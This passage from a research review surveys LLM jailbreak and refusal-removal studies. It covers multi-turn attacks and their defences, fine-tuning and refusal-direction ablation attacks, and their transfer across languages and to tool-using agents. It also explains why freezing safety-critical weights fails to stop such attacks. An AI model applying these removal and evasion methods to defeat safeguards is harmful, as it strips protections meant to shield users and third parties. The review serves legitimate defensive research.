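| Mistral-7B, single-turn and SafeMTData | 15.0% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 45.6% |

Single-turn data lowered the success rate of every multi-turn attack. It produced about two-thirds of the total reduction for Crescendo in each model. Its share was smaller for ActorAttack, about a fifth for Qwen. SafeMTData consists of questions generated by ActorAttack, so its large effect on ActorAttack's success rate may partly reflect training on the same kind of attack.

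The model may not have seen any conversations in the added material. For circuit breaking, Lu and colleagues used SafeMTData's conversations to elicit harmful answers from another model, then paired those answers with single-turn versions of the requests. The improvement could therefore come from the content of the answers, or from having more examples, rather than from training on conversations.

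Ordinary refusal training on the actual conversations also lowered the attacks' success rates against Llama, from 58.5% to 19.5% for ActorAttack and from 34% to 8% for Crescendo. However, needless refusals rose from 9.4% to 37.2%, and the model's score on a coding test fell from 59.2% to 54.3%.

To avoid needless refusals, X-Boundary adds training on harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how a drug damages the body. It trains the model to keep its internal activity for these requests distinct from its activity when it refuses. For Llama, attack success stayed almost as low as with circuit breaking, while needless refusals fell from 34.8% to 14.8%. General ability barely changed. However, on one of the four tests, Llama refused 28.7% of harmless requests, up from 13.7% before any added training.

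### A separate model that watches the conversation

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (STREAM), left the chat model unchanged and trained a small second model on 2,177 conversations in which people had labelled each turn for signs of an attack. When the second model detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the chat model then replies to the message with the warning included.

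A small model trained on conversations lowered the average success rate of Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming from 83.3% to 40.7% for GPT-4.1, from 84.7% to 58.0% for o4-mini and from 80.7% to 57.3% for a version of Llama 3.1. Without the conversation training, the same small model lowered GPT-4.1's rate only to 79.3%, so the training accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The training helped little against X-Teaming, which still succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4.1.

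MMLU scores fell by 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points with STREAM, more than TRACE's largest loss, though Kuo and colleagues describe the models' abilities as comparable with and without it. They give no rate of needless refusals in their main results, and unnecessary warnings on harmless questions might explain some of the drop in scores.

### How far the methods can be compared

Each team's results look strong when set side by side. The table shows attack success before and after each defence:

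| Method and model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% → 22.1% | 56.0% → 31.3% | 91.8% → 34.0% | GPT-4o-mini |
| X-Boundary, Llama-3-8B | 58.5% → 16.5% | 34.0% → 10.0% | Not tested | Classifier for ActorAttack, GPT-4o for Crescendo |
| STREAM, GPT-4.1 | 62.0% → 14.0% | 88.0% → 18.0% | 100% → 90.0% | GPT-4.1 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and judges differ and each team used a different model to write the adaptive attacks. Kuo and colleagues also counted only replies with the worst possible harm score as successes. Before any added training, Crescendo succeeded 56% of the time in one test and 34% in the other, even though the two Llama versions tested are closely related.

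Only the TRACE team's experiments compare TRACE and X-Boundary using the same models, attacks and judges, and the team trained X-Boundary without its usual multi-turn data. TRACE's lead therefore shows that it makes better use of 400 single exchanges, not that single exchanges are better than conversations. The amount and choice of single-turn data may also matter. In Lu and colleagues' test, single-turn data lowered ActorAttack's success rate against Llama by 22 percentage points even without X-Boundary's additions, while in the TRACE team's test, X-Boundary lowered it by one point.

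None of the tests described here compares languages, and *TRACE* does not state the language of its test conversations. English-only training on single prompts has had mixed results in other languages, so TRACE's protection in conversations may not extend to Korean or Yoruba.

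## An English single-turn removal attack tested in French, Chinese and conversations

Refusal training in English or on single exchanges often only partly protects a model in other languages or in conversations. In October 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested in *Shadow Alignment* whether attacks that remove refusal are limited in the same way. They attacked eight open chat models from five organisations by fine-tuning them only on single-turn English questions and answers, then tested some of the altered models in Chinese, in French and in conversations. All eight models are now several generations old.

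### The attack in English

Language models wrote the attack data, 100 harmful questions with answers, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. They tested the attack with 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories that they had kept out of the attack data. The separation was incomplete because they did not hold out fraud, which is also illegal but was a separate category.

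Some models opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, so the researchers read the replies themselves after a first automatic pass. The table gives violation rates, along with each model's average score on six tests of general ability, including knowledge, mathematics and reading:

| Model | Violations before | Violations after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
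| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan-2-7B-Chat | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan-2-13B-Chat | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

The original models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the altered ones to at least 98%. According to Yang and colleagues, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe. With only half of the attack data, the 13-billion-parameter version gave violating answers to 93% of the questions.

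These violation rates mostly measure how often the model complied, because the check was mainly for whether it refused. Two annotators also used a five-point scale to rate the harm in the altered Llama-2-13B's answers, and put 94% of them in the top two categories, "very" and "extreme" harm.

No model's average ability score fell by more than one point, although some individual scores changed more. Baichuan-2-7B dropped from 74.1 to 67.8 on a test of everyday physical knowledge. Llama-2-13B's score on questions in 11 languages fell only from 27.6 to 27.3. This matters for the next test, because a model that could no longer write French could not have given harmful answers in French.

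### The same questions in Chinese and French

Yang and colleagues translated the 200 test questions with Google Translate and sent them to two of the models before and after the attack. The last column below is the share of the original refusals that the attack removed. In Chinese, for example, Llama 2 gave no violating answer to 80.5% of the questions before the attack and to 1.5% afterwards, so the attack removed 79 of the 80.5 points, or 98%.

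| Model | Language | Violations before | Violations after | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | English | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Chinese | 19.5% | 98.5% | 98% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | French | 19.0% | 92.5% | 91% |
| Baichuan-2-13B-Chat | English | 19.0% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Baichuan-2-13B-Chat | Chinese | 7.0% | 88.0% | 87% |
| Baichuan-2-13B-Chat | French | 17.5% | 97.0% | 96% |

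The paper's text gives the original rates as 19.0% in Chinese and 17.5% in French, but its table lists both as French rates, one for each model. The figures above come from the table.

The difference between how safety training and the attack carried over to other languages was clearest in Llama 2. Before the attack, the model refused all 200 questions in English but only about 160 of them in Chinese or French. After the attack, which used only English examples, it refused about one question in English, three in Chinese and 15 in French.

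Some refusals in French were shaky even before the attack. In one reply that the paper reproduces, the unaltered Llama 2 offers in French to help with a request for malicious code, switches to English partway through, and then declines to write the code. Refusals this hesitant may be easier to remove.

Baichuan 2 comes from a Chinese company, and its violation rate before the attack was lowest in Chinese. After the English attack, it also kept the most refusals in Chinese, about 24 of 200. Perhaps refusals in one language partly survive an attack in another if the developer trained them thoroughly. But Llama 2 was equally safe in French and Chinese before the attack, so by this explanation it should have lost about as much safety in both, and it lost somewhat more in Chinese. With two models and two languages besides English, differences of this size could have many causes.

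French and Chinese are both high-resource languages, and both models already refused most harmful requests in them. The experiment therefore can't show what the attack does in a language such as Yoruba, where models may refuse few harmful requests to begin with. Yang and colleagues call the transfer surprising and leave its mechanism to later work. That work began in 2024 with a test of fine-tuning attacks in nine languages.

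### The conversation test

To test conversations, two annotators used 30 held-out questions to talk with the altered models for up to four turns. The first answer was always unsafe, and the second was unsafe in 28 of the 30 conversations. The rate fell slightly at the third and fourth turns but stayed high. The team stopped there because the models could not take in much more text.

The test supports a narrower claim than the successful transfer to multi-turn dialogue that the abstract reports. Every conversation started with the model giving a harmful answer to a single request, which the attack had trained it to do. The annotators then measured whether it kept giving harmful answers. In the conversation that the paper prints, the second and third messages ask for more detail on the first answer and the fourth asks for further help with the same crime, so none of them introduces a new harmful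 aim.

Yang and colleagues also did not hold the same conversations with an unaltered model. As a control, they could have placed the harmful first answer in the original model's history and sent it the same follow-up. This would have tested whether the second harmful answer required the attack or whether the history alone was enough to produce it. Earlier replies do influence later ones, as the experiments with inserted refusals in Llama-3-8B showed.

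Unaltered models also become less safe when a user persists. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second language model press three open models on two harmful requests. At the first turn, 85% to 100% of replies were safe, depending on the model and request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by turn 11 and 15% to 44% by turn 101. These conversations were much longer than the four turns in Yang and colleagues' test, so they don't give a baseline for it. But they show that an unsafe reply late in a conversation isn't by itself evidence of a removal attack.

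The sample is also small. Given 28 of 30 at the second turn, the true rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 98%.

*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) does compare the attacked model with an unaltered one. The attack used the service that let OpenAI's customers train GPT-4 further. When the researchers used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material earlier in its input, the altered model produced harmful content on kinds of request outside the attack data, while the original GPT-4 did not. This suggests that the attack, and not the earlier material alone, made the difference. However, the comparison did not measure refusal over the turns of a conversation.

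There is therefore little evidence that removal transfers to conversations. A fairly simple experiment could provide better evidence by opening with several harmless exchanges, making the first harmful request at the third or fourth turn, and counting refusals in the original and altered models. An attacker has little reason to care about the result, since the altered model already answers 99.5% of harmful requests sent in a single message. But the experiment would show whether single-turn attack data can remove refusals that depend on earlier turns.

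### Removing refusal from models that use tools

More recent tests cover agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent's work resembles a conversation because it calls a tool, receives the output as part of its history, and then selects its next step. But an agent can cause harm through its actions as well as its text.

Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, removed the refusal direction from two sizes of Llama 3.1. They wrote 28 harmful tasks, including blackmail and bribery, and 24 harmless ones, and gave the agents mostly simulated tools. When they asked about the harmful tasks in an ordinary chat, the unaltered models refused all 28. With tools, the results were very different even before the attack:

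| Model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, original | 18 of 28 | 7 | 21 of 24 |
| 70B, refusal direction removed | 26 of 28 | 0 | 19 of 24 |
| 8B, original | 18 of 28 | 3 | 22 of 24 |
| 8B, refusal direction removed | 26 of 28 | 0 | 19 of 24 |

The researchers conclude that the attack, which others had developed for chat, generalises to agents. The table fits that conclusion, since both altered models stopped refusing. However, the original 70B model's refusals had already fallen from 28 in chat to seven with tools, so the attack had only seven left to remove. The original 8B model refused only three times with tools, and a drop from three to zero could be chance. A figure caption also describes the original 8B model as refusing most of the harmful tasks, which contradicts the table.

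Lermen and colleagues used the same permissive system prompt in every test, so the prompt can't explain the gap between chat and tool use, but it may have reduced refusals with tools. They looked only at final outputs, so they could have missed refusals at earlier steps. On some tasks, the agent itself reported whether it had succeeded.

A larger test two years later gave a much less clear result. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, extracted the refusal direction from chat requests in five models and removed it. They then counted refusals in chat and unsafe tool calls, such as retrieving protected patient data without authorisation. Fixed rules decided which calls were unsafe. The table leaves out Gemma-3-27B, whose output with tools became unusable after the removal:

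| Model | Refusals of harmful requests in chat | Harmful requests leading to unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 12.0% → 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 32.5% → 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% → 59% | 45.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 46.0% → 23.5% |

An attack that leaves chat refusals largely intact can't be used to test whether removal carries over to tools. In Qwen, the attack even increased chat refusals. Only Command R's direction passed the researchers' check that removing it barely changes the model's behaviour on harmless requests, and Command R also lost the largest share of its chat refusals. Its unsafe tool calls rose by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of two to ten. This is modest evidence of transfer, from a model that seldom uses tools. Even after the attack, it called a tool for only 23% of the harmful requests.

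The choice of direction probably explains much of the disagreement over Llama-3.1-70B, which both teams tested. Lermen and colleagues followed a method of testing many candidate directions and keeping one that suppresses refusal with few side effects. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs by how far apart it placed harmful and harmless requests, but a direction that separates them widely doesn't necessarily control refusal.

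There are also reasons to expect only partial transfer. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) pushed seven open models' internal activity along a refusal direction extracted from text replies. This changed how often four of the models called a web tool for harmful requests, but the rate did not always move the same way. Without this intervention, about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal, so a model can refuse in words and still act. Refusal and tool use are not fully separate, however. In three set-ups where the models kept using tools for harmless requests, training on plain-text refusals reduced harmful tool calls but did not eliminate them.

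In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) chose requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, then gradually weakened the refusal direction until the refusals stopped. Refusals with tools stopped after less weakening. The researchers call this suggestive, because the directions they used may have fitted one setting better than the other. They extracted one direction from tool use alone and another from both settings combined. For most models they could not extract one from chat alone, because the models refused nearly every harmful request there, leaving too few compliant replies to compare. The experiment therefore shows that refusal with tools is fragile, but not that an attack built on chat data alone would remove it.

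Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight models before any attack and found that moving from chat to tools lowered refusal rates by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The number of turns seems to have mattered less. Refusal rates were higher over a whole multi-step task than for a single request in four models and lower in the other four, with an average difference of about six points. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that results for agents reflect the use of tools more than the length of the conversation.

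All of these tests removed or altered a direction in the models' activity. Evidence on how fine-tuning attacks, the kind Yang and colleagues used, affect tool use is even harder to find. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained a version of its open model GPT-OSS to answer unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while keeping its general ability. OpenAI then trained it further with a browser and a computer terminal to see how dangerous it could become. Because of this further training, the model's later behaviour can't show how the first step alone would have affected its tool use.

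In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on harmless agent tasks refused fewer harmful tasks and completed more of them when acting as web and coding agents. Here too, both the training and the tests involved agent tasks. A direct counterpart to the French and Chinese experiment would train a model only on harmful chat examples, then give it tools and count how many of its remaining refusals disappear.

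## Fine-tuning attacks in nine languages and the weights they share

Yang and colleagues attacked their models only in English. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024, revised in 2025), Poppi, Yong and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks in nine languages, one at a time, against two newer models, Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tried to find out which weights an attack changes and whether several languages share them.

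### Attacks in one language, tests in nine

The attack data were 100 harmful questions with answers from BeaverTails, a public English collection. The team machine-translated them into Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog. They tested the altered models in all nine languages with MultiJail and with Aya Redteaming, another multilingual set of about 1,000 harmful requests. They measured the violation rate, counting a reply as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was.

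An attack in any one language produced high violation rates in the others too. For the English attack on Qwen-2, the paper gives exact figures in five languages. The last column below compares the rise in each language with the rise in English:

| Language | Violations before | Violations after | Rise relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 100% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 87% |
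| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 96% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 61% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 77% |

In Llama-3.1, the English attack raised the rate from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali and from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic. Bengali therefore kept hardly any more protection than Italian in Llama-3.1, although it kept some in Qwen-2.

Yang and colleagues reported this effect in 2023 for French and Chinese, though Poppi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to identify it. Poppi's team adds languages with less digital text, such as Bengali and Tagalog, and attacks that start from a language other than English. A company that lets customers train its models further but screens the training data for harmful content only in English could miss an attack in Tagalog that also stops the model refusing harmful requests in English. The team recommends screening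 in every language.

Poppi and colleagues' rates of around 50% aren't directly comparable with the 88% to 99.5% that Yang and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues mainly checked whether the model refused, while Poppi and colleagues counted a reply only if two judges agreed that it was harmful. A model can probably also answer some MultiJail requests without saying anything harmful.

The strict rule probably also lowers the rates before the attack, which run from 0% to 9.5% here. In their work on shared safety neurons, Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 31% on MultiJail for an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B, though in a partly different set of languages. Some of the replies counted as safe before the attack may therefore be weak or evasive answers rather than refusals.

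The team also tested general knowledge with a translated version of MMLU and say the altered models are about as capable as the originals. That is accurate for Llama, whose scores in English, French, Hindi and Tagalog moved by 1.2 points or less after the English attack. But Qwen-2's score fell from 50.5% to 42.0% in Bengali and from 64.5% to 60.9% in Italian, while its English score rose by about two points. A model that is worse at Bengali would give fewer usable harmful answers in it, which may explain part of the smaller rise there. The attacks in Italian and Chinese lowered the Bengali score by almost the same amount, so the loss doesn't seem to depend on the language of the attack.

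The paper gives one figure per attack, with no range over repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to how they fine-tuned a model. A gap of a few points between two languages may therefore not reflect a real difference, but a rise from 0% to about 50% is far too large to dismiss.

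*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the closest later experiment, which is not a replication because it used harmless training data. It reports that the effect on safety depended heavily on both the training language and the test language. The 2024 attacks, which used harmful data, gave much more uniform results.

### How the team scored each weight

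Poppi and colleagues suspected that attacks transfer because the model keeps its safety-related information in weights that serve all its languages. To test this, they had to find out which of the billions of weight changes in an attack made the model unsafe. A weight can change a lot without affecting harmful requests, so the size of the change is a poor guide. They gave each weight this score, averaged over a set of harmful questions with harmful answers:

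score = |(*w*′ − *w*) × *g*|

Here *w* is the weight before the attack, *w*′ is the weight after it, and *g* is the gradient of the original model's error on the harmful answer. The error measures how improbable that answer is under the original model. A weight with a gradient of 5 that changes by 0.02 scores 0.10. A weight with a gradient of 0.4 that changes by 0.05 scores only 0.02, even though it changed more than twice as much.

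The score is an estimate, and it is most accurate for small weight changes. It also uses the absolute value, so a weight whose change made harmful answers less probable can score as highly as one whose change made them more probable.

The weight change depends only on the attack, so the team could take a single English attack and vary the language of the questions and answers used to compute the gradient. This let them work out which of the attack's changes mattered most for harmful answers in English, Italian or Arabic. For each language they kept the 20% of weights with the highest scores. The scores come from only 16 question-and-answer pairs, though the team saw no particular benefit from using more.

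As a check, they measured how unsafe an unattacked model becomes when it receives only the selected changes. On English requests, the top 20% of changes gave a violation rate similar to that of the fully attacked model. More weights were needed for the same effect when they were ranked by the size of the change alone or by a score called SNIP. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had used SNIP to find safety-critical weights. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight itself, so it estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero, whereas the newer score estimates the effect of this particular attack.

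Poppi and colleagues call the safety-related information sparse, but a fifth of the weights in models of this size is more than a billion. Wei, Huang and colleagues made Llama 2 comply with nearly all harmful requests by removing less than 3% of its weights, though this also reduced its general ability somewhat. The two percentages measure different things, since a model may need only a few weights to refuse while an attack spreads its effect over many more.

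### Measuring the overlap between languages

The team compared two languages using what they call the shared information ratio, which is the number of weights that appear in both languages' sets divided by the size of one set. For example, if a model has 50 weights and each language's set contains the ten with the highest scores, English and Italian sets that share eight weights have a ratio of 80%. Two sets of ten picked at random would share two weights on average, for a ratio of 20%.

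The table shows the overlap between the set for the attack language and the sets for other languages. The last column uses answers to harmless questions in the attack language:

| Model and attack language | Overlap with other languages | Overlap with harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, English | Italian 90.5%, Chinese 71.4%, Bengali 67.7%, Arabic 61.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2, Italian | English 83.4%, Chinese 83.3%, Bengali 58.0%, Arabic 54.3% | 36.1% |
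| Qwen-2, Chinese | Italian 84.6%, English 69.7%, Bengali 50.4%, Arabic 50.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1, English | 98.9% with each of French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1, French | Tagalog 69.3%, Russian 68.9%, English 67.4%, Hindi 67.2% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1, Hindi | Tagalog 71.2%, English 69.9%, French 68.0%, Russian 66.7% | 50.8% |

All of these figures are far above the 20% that random sets would give, but that baseline is too low. Every set for a given attack uses the same weight changes, so a weight that the attack hardly changed gets a low score in every language. In the example with 50 weights, suppose the attack barely changed 25 of them. Each language's ten would then have to come from the other 25. Two sets picked at random from those 25 would share four weights on average, or 40%, even though language played no part in the choice.

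The harmless data control for this built-in overlap if the team used them to score the same English attack, because the weight changes were then identical and only the gradients differed. In Qwen-2, harmful answers in English and Arabic share 61.5% of their most important weights, while harmful and harmless answers in English share 36.2%. In that case, an answer's content seems to matter more than its language. However, the paper is not quite consistent about how the harmless data were used. It describes them as a set for calculating scores, but in one place it describes the baseline as a comparison of harmful with harmless fine-tuning, which would involve two different sets of weight changes and would not control for the shared ones.

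The overlap with harmless data doesn't show how many weights harmless answers in English share with the same answers in Italian. If those two sets also shared 90% of their weights, that would show that Qwen-2 uses much the same weights for English and Italian whatever the subject. This would still help explain why an attack transfers, but the shared weights would not be specific to safety. The harmful sets in different languages are also translations from a single collection, possibly of the same 16 pairs, so some of their overlap may come from the particular questions.

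One result supports the idea that the located weights have a special role in harmful behaviour. When the team gave the original models only the weight changes that were important in both of two languages, the violation rate on English requests rose to roughly that of the attacked model. The harmless baseline stayed safe in the same test.

The figures for the English attack on Llama are hard to explain. French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog all overlap with English by 98.9%, but overlaps after the French and Hindi attacks are about 70%. Poppi and colleagues point to earlier research in which Llama models represented concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages. This could explain why English overlaps more, but not why the figure is identical to a tenth of a percentage point for four such different languages. The shared weight changes alone can't explain it either, because they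 would also have raised the overlap with harmless data.

### Weights that five languages have in common

An attack that works in every language at once might depend on weights that all the languages share. The team therefore counted the weights that appeared in the sets of all five languages they had compared for each model:

| Model and attack language | Shared by all five languages | Overlap with harmless data | Difference |
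|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, English | 45.8% | 36.2% | 9.6 points |
| Qwen-2, Italian | 44.2% | 36.1% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen-2, Chinese | 40.7% | 36.9% | 3.8 points |
| Llama-3.1, English | 97.9% | 49.2% | 48.7 points |
| Llama-3.1, French | 59.5% | 52.7% | 6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1, Hindi | 57.0% | 50.8% | 6.2 points |

Except for the English attack on Llama, the differences are much smaller than before. The comparison is also uneven, because the second column requires a weight to appear in five sets and the third in only two. Each added language can only shrink the shared set. Five random sets would have just 0.16% of their weights in common, compared with 20% for two. A fair baseline would use harmless data in all five languages, and the shared portion there could be well below 36%. But if harmless answers also shared about 45% across five languages, harmful answers would rely on language-independent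 weights no more than harmless ones do.

In the English-attacked Qwen-2, all five languages share 45.8% of the English set, and the harmless set can contain at most 36.2 of those 45.8 points. At least 9.6% of the English set is therefore important for harmful answers in all five languages but not among the most important weights for harmless English answers. Each set contains a fifth of the weights, so this is about 2% of all weights. For the Chinese attack, this minimum is under 1%. The true figures could be much higher, since the weights that all five languages share need not be the ones that overlap with the harmless set.

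The team also gave the original Qwen-2 only the English attack's changes to the shared weights. This produced between 37% and 67% of the full attack's rise in violations, depending on the language. Changes to the shared weights can therefore account for much of an attack's effect in other languages, but a good part of it also depends on other weights.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites the finding as evidence that safety information is "largely language-agnostic", while *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) writes "partially language-agnostic". The Qwen-2 results fit "partially" better, because less than half of each set is shared by all five languages, and Bengali and Arabic consistently overlap less with the attack language than the European languages and Chinese do.

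Methods of this kind may also not locate a stable set of weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published methods for locating safety-related parts of a model, repeating each with ten safety datasets. They measured agreement as the number of weights found in all ten results divided by the number found in any of them, so identical results would score 1. They could not reproduce the method that locates whole layers. For the other three, most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01.

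Agreement dropped further when Li, Su and colleagues left out weights that also mattered for harmless requests, falling from 0.58 to 0.19 for one method on Llama-3-8B. They did not test the score that Poppi and colleagues used, and their datasets differed in content rather than language. But if the located weights depend this much on the choice of harmful questions, a set of weights located using 16 translated pairs may reflect those pairs more than safety in general.

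### A model adapted to Turkish

Poppi and colleagues then tested whether the shared weights would still matter in a model that somebody else had trained further. They chose Defne-llama3.1-8B, a version of Llama-3.1 that its makers had adapted to Turkish with examples of requests and answers. This model was still about as safe as the original. They measured its violation rate on MultiJail before and after giving it the changes located in the attacked Llama-3.1, and machine-translated the requests into Turkish:

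| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| Chinese | 0.9% | 20.7% |
| Turkish | 2.9% | 19.4% |
| Bengali | 7.4% | 18.4% |
| Italian | 1.3% | 11.7% |

The team had not used Turkish to locate the weights, yet the rate rose more in Turkish than in Bengali or Italian. English is apparently the only language in the table that they did use, because the overlap figures for Llama come from English, French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog. The rates in the other languages are better evidence for language-independent weights than the overlap percentages, since they measure behaviour in languages that had no part in the selection.

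The effect is smaller than that of a full attack, which took the original Llama-3.1 above 55% in Italian, Bengali and Arabic. Keeping only the located weights may have lost part of the attack, and part may have conflicted with the Turkish training. The paper gives no matching result for the original Llama in Turkish, so the two explanations can't be separated. It also doesn't report what happens when the adapted model receives an equal number of changes chosen at random or with harmless data, so some of the rise could come from combining two differently trained models.

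### Freezing the located weights

If an attack works by changing a particular set of weights, freezing those weights might seem to stop it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could do this by keeping them fixed while training adjusts the rest.

Wei, Huang and colleagues had already tried freezing weights in Llama-2-7B and found that it offered little protection. They trained the model on ordinary harmless examples, which can also weaken refusal, and counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Freezing about two-thirds of the weights cut the success rate from 53% to 23% with ten training examples, but only from 94% to 89% with 100. They suggested that training might create new routes through the unfrozen weights that avoid the original safety mechanism.

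Poppi and colleagues looked for such a route. They froze the weights that all five languages shared, repeated the attack and then located the important changes again. The table shows Qwen-2's violation rates after the full English attack and after it received only the located changes, first from the ordinary attack and then from the attack with frozen weights:

| Language | Full attack, nothing frozen | Located changes from ordinary attack | Located changes from attack with frozen weights |
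|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.8% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| Italian | 50.2% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| Chinese | 48.6% | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| Bengali | 40.0% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 23.8% | 17.5% |

Freezing did not protect the model. The attack changed other weights instead, and those changes were almost as harmful and still worked across languages. The last column gives the rate for an otherwise original model into which the team put the new changes. The rate for the attacked model itself was probably higher, as it was in the ordinary attack.

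The evidence for alternative pathways is the violation rate in the last column. The team also cites the lack of overlap between the old and new weights, but the overlap would have been zero whatever the attack did. A frozen weight doesn't change, so its score is zero and it can't appear in the new set.

A second result is harder to interpret. After freezing, all five languages in Qwen-2 shared 99.9% of the new set, up from 45.8%. Poppi and colleagues explain that few safety-related weights remained, so every language had to rely on the same ones. But then weights of little importance should have filled the rest of each language's set, and those would probably differ between languages. The overlap may reflect how the weights change under freezing rather than anything about safety.

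Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* because they measured refusal directly in the attacked models. They located whole layers instead of single weights in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they replaced one layer's activity in the attacked version with that of the original and looked for the earliest layer at which refusals returned. Then they froze everything up to that layer and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples.

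Before the attack, Llama refused 92% to 96% of the harmful test requests. With 18 of its 32 layers frozen, it refused 0% to 1% after the attack, about the same as with nothing frozen. The other five models also refused almost nothing. Lee and colleagues searched the frozen Llama for the point at which refusals returned and found that this point had moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. The attack had damaged refusal in the layers above the frozen ones, much as the idea of alternative pathways predicts.

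Freezing did lower the rate of unsafe replies in all six models, though only slightly in Llama. In the larger OLMo model, the rate fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of the additional safe replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and about two-thirds of such replies included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also preserved refusal in Llama when the attack used ten harmful examples, but not when it used 25. In mixed training data, it worked when 5% of the examples were harmful and mostly failed at 15%. Freezing could help a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can add more. These experiments did not compare languages.

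### Defences that do not rely on freezing alone

Other defences face a similar problem. *Safety Anchor*, a defence paper from May 2026, tested methods that keep the weights close to their original values during further training. It reports that harmful behaviour rose sharply even while the overall distance from those values stayed stable. It attributes this to redundancy, meaning that many combinations of weights produce harmful answers, so limiting one kind of change leaves others open.

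Some recently proposed defenses are applied before an attacker has access to the model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two earlier methods during safety training. One disturbs the model's internal activity so that refusal becomes less sensitive to later changes, and the other weakens the gradients that harmful training would follow. The developer doesn't need to see the customer's data, which would be an advantage if an attack could be in any of nine languages.

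*Gradient Immunity* (2026) instead considers a developer who publishes most of a model's weights for further training and protects a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. Its threat model excludes attackers who remove, replace or bypass the protected part, on the grounds that this requires much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning. However, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could get around frozen layers without changing them.

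Poppi and colleagues noted that the defences they knew of had been developed and tested only for English. Their results suggest testing each defence against attack data in several languages, including ones absent from its safety training, and measuring refusal in all of them. A defence that blocks fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples in English might not block fine-tuning on the same examples in Bengali, because the two attacks change partly different weights.

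## Removing a single refusal direction across languages

A fine-tuning attack can change billions of weights, but an attack on a model's internal activity can have a much smaller target. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used English prompts to show that removing one direction from the internal activity of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues then found that a direction calculated from English prompts also removes refusal in languages such as Korean and Russian, and that directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai work about as well. Ivanova later reported much weaker results for directions calculated from two languages in which the model rarely refuses.

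### Calculating, removing and adding the direction

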